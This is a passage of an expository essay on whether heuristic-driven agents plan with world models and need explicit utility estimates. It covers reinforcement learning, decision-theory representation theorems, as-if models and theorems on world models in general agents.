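# Whether acting on heuristics counts as planning with a model, and whether long-term optimisation needs explicit utility estimates

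## What heuristics, models, plans and utility estimates are

An agent is anything that takes in information about its situation and acts on it, such as an animal, a person or a chess program. Some agents do well over long periods, and there are two possible explanations. The agent may predict what its actions would lead to, work out how good each result would be, and pick the action with the best result. Or it may follow rules shaped by experience or evolution, without predicting or calculating anything when it acts. The behaviour can look much the same either way.

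This leaves two questions about agents that seem to act on learned rules. The planning question is whether such an agent is better described as planning with an internal model of the world. The utility question is whether pursuing a long-term goal requires estimates, stored or worked out on the spot, of how much good each option will bring. People easily confuse the two because they usually picture a planner as using a model to predict outcomes and numbers to compare them.

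But an agent can have a model without values, or values without a model. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, recount the classic case of a model without values. Rats that had wandered around a maze with no reward in it later learned the way to a reward there faster than rats new to the maze. This is usually interpreted to mean that they had learned where the corridors led before any place in the maze had value to them. Engineers also build models without values deliberately. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) cites earlier work on models pretrained without any reward, and splits planning into a world model, which predicts what hypothetical actions would do, and a planner, which generates, evaluates and improves candidate sequences of actions. The reverse case is an animal that assigns "left" a high value, built up from past rewards, but has no record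 of what lies to the left.

### The terms

A policy is the rule that maps an agent's situation to its action. It can be a table with one row per situation, a neural network, or a search through thousands of possible futures. Agents that plan also have policies, so we can't tell whether an agent plans just from the fact that it has one.

A heuristic is a rule that picks an action from a few features of the situation and ignores much of the other information available. A trained heuristic is one that learning or evolution has shaped because it led to good results in the past. In research on search algorithms, a heuristic is instead a function that approximates how good a state is. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, uses the word in this second sense. A chess program's quick score for a position is a heuristic in that sense, but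 "value estimate" is a clearer name for it.

The other terms come mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* gives the standard set-up. There is a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *T* for which state an action leads to, and a reward function *R* for what the agent gets on arriving there. The value of an action *a* in a state *s*, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it takes that action. Leaving aside any discount for delay, and assuming the agent goes on to choose well:

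*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) × [*R*(*s′*) + *V*(*s′*)]

The sum runs over the possible next states *s′*, and *V*(*s′*) is the value of the best action available in each. Suppose action 1 in state 3 has a 40% chance of leading to state 4, and arriving there gives a reward of 10. That outcome adds 0.4 × 10 = 4 to the value of action 1, plus 0.4 times the reward the agent can expect after state 4.

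A value estimate is the number an agent itself assigns to a quantity like *Q* or *V*. It differs from reward, which the agent receives immediately. A state can give no reward and still have a high value because rewards usually follow it. A value estimate also differs from a utility function in decision theory, which assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences. An agent can have a utility function without representing any of those numbers internally.

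A world model is information that can be used to predict the next state from the current state and an action. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *Agentic World Modeling*, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) deliberately leave actions out of their definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. Roughly, they count a network as having a world model if a simple function can compute the state of the world from the network's internal activity, with some further conditions to exclude trivial cases. A network that tracks the positions of pieces on a board could meet this definition without containing any information about what a move would do.

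An agent's model is explicit if it is in a part of the agent that one can query separately. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes this as direct access to a learned transition mechanism and gives the game-playing program MuZero as an example. The model is implicit if its information exists only in how the agent acts or computes.

Decision-time planning means choosing an action by forming possible courses of action and evaluating their predicted consequences. From here on, "planning" without a qualifier means decision-time planning.

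### Model-based and model-free

The equation above suggests two ways for an agent to get a value. A model-based agent keeps *T* and *R* and computes the right-hand side when it needs the value. A model-free agent stores the left-hand side as a number and corrects that number after each experience. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, call this storage "caching" and note that the version they study retrieves exactly the quantities that a search through a model computes when they are needed.

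Working out the right-hand side takes a lot of computation. Kuperwajs and colleagues note that an agent making *N* decisions with *K* options at each faces *K* to the power *N* sequences, which is about a trillion for twenty decisions with four options each. Caching avoids this search. The usual method moves the stored value of a state slightly towards the sum of the reward that follows and the stored value of the next state. But if a route closes or a reward loses its worth, the cached value stays out of date until the agent relearns it from experience, whereas a search takes account of the change as soon as the model includes it.

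Many agents mix the two, for instance by searching a few steps ahead and using cached values for everything beyond that. Daw and colleagues describe model-based and model-free control as the ends of a spectrum.

In machine learning, labels such as "model-based" describe how an agent was trained, so they don't settle whether the trained agent plans. The survey *World Models* (2026) distinguishes two uses of a learned model. An agent can search through the model when it makes a decision, or a reactive policy can learn during training from experience that the model simulates. In the second case the training method is model-based, but the trained agent only reacts, and switching off the model after training would not change its behaviour.

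Conversely, model-free training may produce an agent that has an internal model or that plans. Li and colleagues mention reports of navigation agents trained this way that developed what look like internal maps. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, based on experiments inside a puzzle-playing network, that such training can produce a planner.

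The same caution applies to values. In actor-critic methods, a common family, one component (the critic) learns values and uses them to train another (the actor), which holds the policy. Daw and colleagues remark in a footnote that only the policy determines the decisions, so the critic can be necessary for training but unused afterwards. Evolutionary methods don't estimate the values of states even during training. They try out many policies, keep the ones that collected the most reward, vary those and repeat.

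### Four rats at a fork

An invented example illustrates the differences. Four hungry rats each come to a fork with food on the left and water on the right. To a hungry rat, the food is worth 10 and the water 5. Each rat knows the fork in a different way, and all four go left.

The planner has a model in which left leads to food and right leads to water. It assigns each a value based on what it is worth to the planner at the moment, and compares the two values, 10 for food and 5 for water.

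The cacher stores two numbers, 10 for turning left and 5 for turning right, but no record of what the rewards were. After each turn, it moved that turn's number part of the way, say a tenth, towards the reward it had just received. The number for left started at 0 and was 1 after one visit, 1.9 after two, and almost 10 after many.

The habit rat has only a strong tendency to turn left at this fork. The tendency grew because left turns went well in the past. The rat has no numerical estimate of how good the left arm is.

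The rule rat has the same tendency and one more rule: "if full, go right."

Psychologists use the word "habit" for both the cacher and the habit rat, which causes some confusion. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes a model-free account in which habits are associations between actions and their long-run values. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects that model-free learning depends entirely on the worth of outcomes, while true habits do not depend on outcomes. The objection matters for whether long-term optimisation needs explicit utility estimates, because the cacher has value estimates and the habit rat has none.

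Suppose someone feeds all four rats until food is worth nothing to them, then puts them back at the fork. The planner now values the left arm at 0 and the right arm at 5, so it goes right. The cacher still values the left arm at 10, so it goes left. If it finds nothing worthwhile there, its estimate for the left arm falls by a tenth of its current value with each visit. The estimate drops below 5 after the seventh visit, and the cacher then switches to the right arm. The habit rat also goes left, and how soon it stops depends on how its learning method responds to a disappointing turn. The rule rat goes right at once.

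In a revaluation test, an experimenter changes an outcome's value, or the route to it, and checks whether the agent's behaviour adjusts before it has relearned from experience. Psychologists run these tests on animals and people, normally without delivering the outcome during the test, so any change in behaviour must come from what the subject already knew.

The cacher and the habit rat both fail the test at the fork, so failing it leaves the question of utility estimates open. The planner and the rule rat both pass, although the rule rat made no predictions or comparisons. It responded to its own fullness as it would to a light.

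Niv, Joel and Dayan, in *A normative perspective on motivation*, suggest that habits can direct behaviour properly only in motivational states that were present during training, so the rule rat has either been full at this fork before or inherited the equivalent of that experience. A cacher that kept separate numbers for "hungry at the fork" and "full at the fork" would pass the revaluation test for the same reason. The test is therefore evidence about planning only to the extent that the change is new to the agent, and judging that requires knowing the agent's history as well as its behaviour.

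A further test can distinguish between the two rats that passed. All four rats get hungry again and watch through a window while somebody swaps the food and water.

| Rat | World model | Value estimates | Hungry | Just fed | Hungry, has seen the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | yes | yes, computed on the spot | left | right | right |
| Cacher | no | yes, stored | left | left | left |
| Habit rat | no | no | left | left | left |
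| Rule rat | no | no | left | right | left |

After the swap, only the planner goes right. But we can imagine a rat that also has a rule for swaps, and a rat with enough rules will pass any finite list of tests. Li and colleagues give an extreme example, a program that perfectly predicts every board position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. They think it is unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game.

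Behaviour is still some evidence of whether an agent uses a model or a stored list of rules. Ten independent yes-or-no facts about a maze make 1,024 combinations. An agent with a rule for each would have to learn and store all of them, whereas a model only has to include the ten facts and how they affect the result. An agent that copes with many changes it has never met before is therefore probably not relying on a stored list. This is only an argument from plausibility, and it gets weaker the more an agent has seen. Kuperwajs and colleagues call planning inherently unobservable. Researchers mostly infer it by fitting models to people's choices, and some have argued that what looks like model-based choice can come from a more sophisticated kind of model-free learning.

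### Two definitions of planning

The rats are easy to classify because we stipulated how they work internally. How we classify a real brain or a trained network depends on which of two main definitions we use.

Reinforcement learning usually uses the strict definition of planning. As Bush and colleagues report it, an agent plans if it uses an explicit world model to select the actions with the best predicted long-term consequences. Their standard example is MuZero, which runs a tree search over a learned model before each move. The amount of search does not matter. The planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* runs its model 9 times per decision and the strongest competing method runs its model 9,000 times, but both count as planning.

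Bush and colleagues needed a different definition of planning, because a model-free agent by definition lacks an explicit world model and so could never plan in the strict sense, whatever it computes internally. Under their functional definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of potential future actions, evaluates these plans by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The predictions can come from any source. They argue that this definition stays close to how neuroscientists and classical AI researchers already use the word.

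MuZero plans under both definitions. So does the planner at the fork, provided its knowledge of the two arms is stored where one could query it. If Bush and colleagues are right, the network they studied, which solves the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, plans under the functional definition only. A reactive policy that learned inside a world model and now runs without one plans under neither definition, unless it has learned to do some planning of its own. The cacher, the habit rat and the rule rat don't plan under either definition.

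Both definitions have a weakness. Under the strict one, two networks could carry out the same computation, but only the one whose designer had put the model in a separate component would count. The functional one depends heavily on what "evaluate" means. Bush and colleagues reasonably accept signs that an agent avoids or improves bad plans as evidence of evaluation, but somebody has to judge when a change in a network's activity amounts to improving a plan. The functional definition still seems better for the planning question, because an experiment on a trained agent could support either answer, whereas the strict definition settles the question before any experiment.

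The definitions also differ on whether planning requires utilities. Kuperwajs and colleagues define planning as simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and choosing the one that maximizes expected value, so their definition requires values. In classical AI, planning is a search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal state, and the only evaluation it needs is whether a state meets the goal. A rat that has a map of the maze and the single goal of reaching food plans in this sense without assigning a number to how good food is. Utilities of 1 for reaching the food and 0 for not reaching it can describe the rat's preferences, but this is an as-if description, which fits the rat's choices without claiming that the rat calculates anything.

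On the strict view, a trained rule is never planning, however well it works. The functional view holds that some trained agents plan and others don't, and that you have to look inside an agent to tell whether it does. Others argue from performance that an agent that succeeds at enough different goals must have a model in its policy, even if nobody can find it as a separate part. On a deflationary view, simple rules suited to their environment produce most of the behaviour, and calling this "planning" means only that the agent acts as if it planned.

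There is also disagreement about whether agents need explicit utility estimates. Some hold that an agent with coherent preferences already has a utility function, whatever it computes. Others hold that an agent needs internal value estimates to succeed over the long term, and still others that these estimates are needed during training but the trained agent can drop them. The habit rat finds the better arm without estimating the value of either, which counts against the claim that every successful agent needs value estimates, though choosing between two arms requires little long-term optimisation.

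## What representation theorems in decision theory prove about utility

Representation theorems are the mathematical basis for the view that an agent with coherent preferences already has a utility function, whatever the agent computes. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) give the typical form of these theorems in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*. If an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, there is a probability function and a utility function such that ranking the options by expected utility reproduces those preferences. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The first question Mongin (1997) lists about this rule, in *Expected Utility Theory*, is what the utility numbers refer to.

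### A utility scale from one indifference

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known theorem in 1944. It concerns choices between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with known probabilities, and it has four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
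- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, when the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if one can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

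Suppose a woman could win a holiday, a dinner or nothing, and she prefers them in that order. A friend offers her the choice between the dinner and a ticket that might win the holiday, and keeps raising the ticket's chance of winning. At 20% she no longer minds which she gets. Give the holiday a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. Since she is indifferent, the dinner must have the same expected utility as the ticket:

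*u*(dinner) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

We can use this number to predict choices she hasn't made yet. A 50% chance of the dinner has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and a 15% chance of the holiday has 0.15, so we predict that she will take the chance of the holiday. The prediction depends on the independence axiom. She regards the dinner and the 20% ticket as equally good, so the axiom implies that a 50% chance of the dinner is as good to her as a 50% chance of the ticket, which amounts to a 10% chance of the holiday. If she takes the 50% chance of the dinner instead, she has broken an axiom and no set of utilities fits her choices.

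The 0.2 is the point at which she became indifferent. It doesn't mean that the dinner would give her a fifth of the pleasure of the holiday, because nobody asked her how much she would enjoy the dinner. She might enjoy the holiday only a little more than the dinner but like taking risks, or she might enjoy it far more than five times as much but dislike risk, and we can't tell which from her preferences.

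The choice of 1 for the holiday and 0 for nothing was also arbitrary. If they are 100 and 20 instead, the dinner has a utility of 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 36, and every prediction stays the same. The utilities are unique only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. On any such scale, the step from nothing to the dinner is a fifth of the step from nothing to the holiday. But the ratio of one outcome's utility to another's changes with the choice of zero, so it is meaningless to say that one outcome has twice the utility of another.

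Daniel Bernoulli's older theory, from 1738, starts with utilities and derives choices from them. Moscati (2024), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, describes the process this would involve if taken literally. The agent works out the utility of each outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results, repeats this for every lottery and picks the one with the highest total. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, the agent just ranks the lotteries and picks the one it prefers most. Moscati points out that their utility function plays no part in the decision. People often treat the two versions as one theory, so they can easily think a theorem about preferences shows something about how agents calculate.

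### Probabilities from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives them from preferences, along with utilities. The agent chooses between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for example, means staying dry if it rains and carrying a useless umbrella if it doesn't. Savage's best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, serves the same purpose as the independence axiom. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states make no difference to which act the agent prefers.

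Suppose someone can win the same prize by betting either on rain tomorrow or on drawing a marked ball from an urn of 100. She bets on rain if 59 balls are marked and on the urn if 61 are. The probability of rain that fits her choices is therefore about 0.6. Savage's method is similar, but instead of using an urn, he divides the possible states into many small events on which the agent is equally willing to bet. If an agent satisfies all his axioms, exactly one probability function fits her choices, and the utilities that go with it are again unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

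This uniqueness relies on the assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Suppose a man doesn't mind whether he wins €10 if it rains or €10 if it stays dry. The standard representation gives rain a probability of 1/2. But he may think the probability is 1/3 and find money twice as useful on wet days, when he needs a taxi. The two prizes are then still equally attractive, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1, and his bets are the same. As Meacham and Weisberg note, the standard theorems cannot represent such agents correctly, and people are arguably among them.

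Savage's theorem doesn't show that the agent has a world model, though the probabilities in it look a little like one. The theorist specifies which outcome each act has in each state, so the theorem doesn't show whether the agent could predict those outcomes. The probabilities also needn't match the real chances, whereas other theorems recover a model of the real environment from a successful policy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the formalism doesn't even require us to interpret probabilities as degrees of belief.

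### Coherent choices without calculation

An agent that follows a fixed rule can satisfy the axioms. Suppose an experimenter offers a rat pairs of cups, each with some chance of containing food, and paints the cups with a higher chance darker. The rat always goes to the darker cup. Although it only compares shades, its choices between these lotteries satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and utilities of 1 for food and 0 for no food reproduce every choice.

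If the experimenter reverses the paint so that the darkest cups are the least likely to contain food, the rat goes to the worse cup every time. Nothing in the rat has changed, and its choices still satisfy the axioms, but the utilities that fit them are now 0 for food and 1 for no food, as if the rat preferred no food.

Meacham and Weisberg make the same point with a cash machine, which can be represented as a human bank teller who never tires but isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximizes expected utility, gets a blow to the head. It gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but doesn't change his preferences, meaning his dispositions to act. Holmes now wants Irene Adler to be in danger, yet he keeps acting to protect her. The theorem still assigns him his old utilities, because it depends only on his preferences.

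Economists who use the theory have mostly accepted this. In a 1948 article, which Moscati quotes, Milton Friedman and Savage claimed only that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility". It did not matter to them whether psychologists could find any evidence of the calculation. They gave the example of an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict well by supposing that he knows the formulas for the best directions, judges the angles exactly by eye and calculates instantly. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, trusted this supposition because a player who couldn't reach essentially the same result would not be an expert, though he didn't believe that players do the calculation.

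*Three kinds of 'as-if' claims* (Lehtinen 2013) shows that economists use "as if" in several ways. Sometimes it marks an inaccuracy too small to matter, as when an engineer treats a pendulum as if there were no air. It can also introduce a description that gets the behaviour right but attributes unrealistic thoughts to the subject, as seems to be the case with the billiard player.

Friedman's argument is a good reason to expect expert results from the billiards player in the conditions where he became an expert, but a much weaker reason to expect them elsewhere. Suppose somebody tilts the table slightly and tells the player by how much. A player who really used the formulas could add a term for the slope and make the next shot, while one who relied on trained habits would probably miss for a while. The as-if description fits both players equally well before the tilt, but we can only predict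 the next shot after it if we know something about how the player chooses his shots.

### What the utilities are

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, distinguishes two readings of the theory. Philosophers typically favour the mentalistic reading, on which utilities and degrees of belief are psychologically real. The behaviouristic reading, on which these quantities merely represent the agent's preferences, is more common among economists. Okasha argues that the mentalistic reading is better for describing how agents choose, but that saying how they should choose requires the behaviouristic one.

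Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, sides with the economists, even for people who want to explain choices by beliefs and desires. Everyday explanations involve broad attitudes, as when someone drinks from a mug because she wants coffee and believes there is coffee in it. The preferences in decision theory are about much more specific outcomes, such as drinking coffee in the morning when she isn't late and there is enough left for her flatmate. Thoma finds it implausible that people have a separate attitude to each of these outcomes, even when they choose deliberately and for good reasons. She would rather treat the preferences as descriptions of choices and infer the broader desires from their pattern.

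Thoma argues that choices have many different causes, including habit, impulse and long deliberation, and that one formalism can cover them all as long as the choices are consistent. Her argument doesn't require the old behaviourist view that there is nothing in the mind to study. Researchers have applied the formalism fruitfully to rats and pigeons. She does concede to the mentalists that options must be described as the agent believes or perceives them to be. Otherwise a person who takes a mug of tea because she thinks it is coffee would seem to have changed her preferences.

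The generality that attracts Thoma is a drawback for anyone trying to find out whether an agent stores value estimates. Because the formalism works equally well for habit and deliberation, we can't use it to determine which of them produced a choice.

Interpretationists believe that there is no fact about what an agent wants beyond the best interpretation of how it behaves. On this view, to have a utility function is just to have preferences with the right pattern. Interpretationists can appeal to the philosopher David Lewis, who described decision theory as a systematic account of platitudes about belief, desire, preference and choice (quoted in Thoma). They can say that Holmes still has his own desires after the blow, because nothing he would do reveals Moriarty's desires.

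Meacham and Weisberg answer that this adds an assumption to the theorem, namely that the functions it assigns are the agent's real beliefs and utilities. They ask whether the assumption is empirical. If it is, the evidence on human choice counts against it. In the usual form of a problem devised by Maurice Allais, people first choose between €1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of €5 million, an 89% chance of €1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of €1 million and a 10% chance of €5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first case and the chance of €5 million in the second. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies

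*u*(1 million) > 0.10 × *u*(5 million) + 0.89 × *u*(1 million), so 0.11 × *u*(1 million) > 0.10 × *u*(5 million),

and the second implies 0.10 × *u*(5 million) > 0.11 × *u*(1 million). No utilities satisfy both.

More ordinary behaviour is also a problem. Meacham and Weisberg observe that many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not on a $2,295 computer. We could account for this by supposing that these people get a special satisfaction from a bargain on groceries. If we adjust the utilities to fit every impulse and bias, however, utility becomes whatever is left of preference after we take out belief, and the claim that people maximize it has very little content.

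A weaker claim is that the theory describes people approximately. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories at the same level of abstraction describe them better. An even weaker claim is that the functions would be accurate if people's preferences satisfied the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg object that nobody has evidence about such people, who might reach coherent preferences by an entirely different rule.

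The assumption could instead be true by definition, if "utility" means whatever number the theorem assigns. Evidence then can't refute it, but people who break the axioms have no utilities. The advice to maximize expected utility also becomes empty, because anyone who has utilities in this sense already follows it. This is hard to reconcile with Okasha's view that we need the behaviouristic reading for norms. A defender could say that the norm is to have coherent preferences. Meacham and Weisberg consider a similar reply and object that an agent can no longer use such a norm to choose an option, since any option maximizes expected utility given some beliefs and utilities.

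The case against using representation theorems to define human beliefs and desires seems strong to me only against accounts that rely on the theorems alone.

An interpretationist can also consider emotions, memories and what people say, but then the theorem is only a small part of the interpretation. Whether utilities are only patterns in preferences or something more, the theorem doesn't show that an agent stores or computes estimates of them. If they are only patterns, an agent can have them without any estimates, and if they are something more, the theorem doesn't show that the agent has them.

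The same preferences can also be represented in more than one way. *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (Zynda 2022, first published in 2000) shows that preferences satisfying the axioms are also compatible with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. Suppose an agent's degrees of belief are the squares of the original probabilities, so that rain and no rain, at 0.5 each, both become 0.25. These beliefs add up to 0.5, but probabilities would have to add up to 1. If the agent then multiplies each utility by the square root of the belief, which is the original probability, it makes the same choices as before.

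Something similar works for utilities. If we replace each utility *u* with 2 to the power *u*, the holiday becomes 2, the dinner about 1.15 and nothing 1. If we then raise each number to the power of its probability and multiply the results instead of adding, the ranking of lotteries stays the same.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* examines whether such alternatives describe different psychologies or are just different notations for the same one, as Celsius and Fahrenheit are for temperature. Choices can't settle this, since the alternatives all imply the same choices.

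### Whether heuristic models describe the real process

Gerd Gigerenzer and other advocates of heuristics think that economists should stop settling for as-if models. They propose simple rules that are meant to be the actual steps people take. One of these, the priority heuristic, applies to choices between two lotteries with prizes:

1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the best prize on offer, take the lottery with the better worst outcome.
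2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the lottery where the worst outcome is less likely.
3. Otherwise, take the lottery with the higher best outcome.
4. If the best outcomes are equal, take the lottery where the best outcome is more likely.

Someone using this rule to choose between €40 for certain and a 50% chance of €100 stops at the first step. The worst outcomes are €40 and nothing, which differ by more than €10, so she takes the €40 without assigning utilities or multiplying anything.

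Moscati argues that this is an as-if model too. Its advocates say that when one lottery's average payoff is at least twice the other's, people don't use the heuristic and take the lottery with the higher average. If the chance of €100 rises to 79%, the gamble's average payoff is €79, less than twice €40, so the heuristic still applies and she takes the €40. At 80%, the average is exactly twice €40, so she should take the gamble. To tell which case applies, she would have to work out the averages, which is the kind of calculation the heuristic was supposed to avoid. Moscati adds that people don't notice themselves checking for differences of a tenth, and that experiments suggest they don't ignore the outcomes between the best and the worst.

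He makes the same case against cumulative prospect theory, the leading behavioural alternative to expected utility. The theory treats outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and replaces probabilities with decision weights, so that a probability of 0.5 might count as 0.25. The formula is hard even for specialists to calculate. Simpler heuristics, such as taking the lottery with the best worst outcome, are more plausible as descriptions of how people decide, but they don't predict people's choices well.

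Moscati doesn't consider any of this a fault. He thinks a model can usefully explain and predict choices even if its mechanism is fictional, and he allows that future decision theory might justify a more realistic interpretation.

Moscati's argument about the boundary of the priority heuristic is convincing, at least if the boundary is meant to be part of the process. His appeal to introspection and people's poor arithmetic is less convincing, because people's visual systems judge distances roughly right even though people can't consciously solve the geometry involved. Moscati replies that unconscious calculations are just stories supported by the choices they predict, as any as-if model is. But a claim about a process also has implications for which information a person looks at first, how long a decision takes, or whether some neurons track value. Researchers can check these, so evidence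 other than choices can support a process model, but not an as-if model.

### Limits on calculation

Herbert Simon, whose work in the 1950s started the heuristic approach, objected that real agents can't carry out the maximization the theory describes. They don't know all their options, can't foresee all the consequences and don't have time to compare them. He proposed that people search only until they find an option that is good enough, which he later called satisficing.

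This objection to the claim that people calculate expected utilities is hard to answer. The as-if reading doesn't include that claim, so whether the objection affects it depends on whether an agent can get the same results with less computation. Sometimes it can, as in a game where two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile and whoever takes the last one wins. A player who leaves a multiple of four after each turn will win from every winnable position, without looking ahead.

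Satisficing can be optimal. Suppose a woman is selling a house. Each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between €200,000 and €300,000, she can't go back to an offer she has refused, and waiting for another one costs her €2,000. She accepts the first offer of at least €280,000. If she has an offer of exactly €280,000, there is a 20% chance that the next one will be higher, and a higher offer would exceed it by €10,000 on average. The expected gain from waiting is 0.2 × €10,000 = €2,000, which equals the cost of waiting. She therefore uses the same threshold as an agent that maximizes its expected money, even if she learned it from her mother and has never thought about probabilities.

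If her threshold were €270,000 instead, the expected gain from waiting at that price would be 0.3 × €15,000 = €4,500. She would be acting as if each wait cost her €4,500, perhaps because she hates having strangers in the house. Someone who sees only her threshold can't tell whether she has made a mistake about money or has a good reason to sell sooner.

Simon's objection does affect the as-if reading in harder problems. Friedman's defence requires experts to reach essentially the same result as the full calculation would. Even the best human chess players don't play as if they had calculated every line to the end, because no one knows a rule that gives the same moves with little computation. An as-if description that included the limits on their thinking might still fit their choices, but it would then have to describe part of how they think.

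### Utilities and long-term goals

Some argue that agents that do well in the long run will at least have the pattern of preferences that the theorems require. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little for each improvement. If it starts with C, it will pay to swap C for B, B for A, and A for C, which leaves it with C and less money. Over a long period it could lose a great deal. But this is only a reason to avoid the losses. A rule such as "never take back something you have traded away" prevents them in this case without any utilities, and if nobody offers the full cycle of trades, the agent faces no pressure to change its preferences.

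An agent's behaviour rarely reveals enough of its preferences to determine its utilities, even if those preferences are perfectly coherent. The theorems use the agent's preferences between all the lotteries or acts in their domain, most of which it will never face. Someone watching a trained agent follow one policy in one environment has much less information. For example, a utility function that assigns every outcome the same number makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with whatever the agent does.

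The difference between a utility and a value estimate matters for long-term goals, because an outcome may then be a whole course of events, such as a complete game. The theorem assigns a utility to the complete game, but a value estimate applies to a position partway through and depends on what is likely to happen from there and how the agent will play.

The four hungry rats at the fork all choose food over water, so the same utilities fit all of them, including the habit rat, which has no estimate of how good either arm is. An agent's choices can rule out every expected-utility description of it, as many people's choices in Allais's problem do, provided that we don't redescribe the outcomes to save the theory. When a description does fit, we can use it to predict choices the agent hasn't yet made. But coherent choices are no evidence either way about whether an agent plans or stores value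 estimates.

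## Mathematical results on what a successful policy must encode

Successful choices might show that an agent has a world model, even though coherent choices don't. To keep reaching its goals, an agent must act in ways that suit its environment, so its policy may have to contain information about how that environment works. Several theorems concern how much information the policy must contain and which kinds of success require it.

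### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published an influential early theorem in a paper called *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator keeps something steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. The title suggests that nothing can control its environment well without a model of it.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem proves much less. They describe it as a result about a regulator that makes the state of its environment as predictable as possible. Under several strong assumptions, this regulator must have a deterministic policy, meaning it always takes the same action in the same situation. Conant and Ashby then interpret the policy as a model, in which the action for each state represents that state.

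Suppose a heating controller chooses "high" in cold weather, "low" in mild weather and "off" in hot weather. We can tell the weather from the setting, so in a weak sense the settings represent the weather. But in a deep cellar that stays at the same temperature all year, a controller that is always off does the job perfectly. Its policy is deterministic too, so if a deterministic policy were enough to count as a model, this controller would count, although its setting is the same in all weathers. Richens and colleagues therefore don't accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model.

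Even the first controller may have no information about what would happen if it chose "high" on a hot day. A world model has to include the results of actions that the agent doesn't take.

### Agents that succeed at many goals

A theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that an agent must have learned a predictive model of the world if it succeeds at a wide enough range of goals. They were partly responding to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it.

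Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and it never changes. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in it, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple goals, called sub-goals, and its depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

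The agent has a goal-conditioned policy, which takes as input a goal and everything that has happened so far. The theorem assumes that the policy is deterministic and that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best chance any policy could achieve. *δ* is the agent's maximum failure rate, a measure of regret. If the best possible robot would deal with the faulty machine 80% of the time, a robot with a *δ* of 0.25 must do so at least 60% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's training or internal structure, and doesn't require the agent to satisfy axioms like those of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

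Given such a policy, an observer can calculate an estimate *P̂* of any transition probability *P*. The error is at most:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

For example, if a transition has a probability of 0.5 and a perfect agent can handle goals up to depth 51, *δ* is 0 and the error is at most √(0.5 / 50) = 0.10, so the estimate is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the agent's success rate may instead be as low as half the best possible, *δ* is 0.5 and the error is at most √(0.5 / 25), or about 0.14.

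Greater depth can make up for poor performance. An agent that achieves only 1% of the best possible success rate still gives an error of at most 0.10 if it maintains this level up to depth 5,001. The bound is less informative for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the conditions.

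### How choices reveal probabilities

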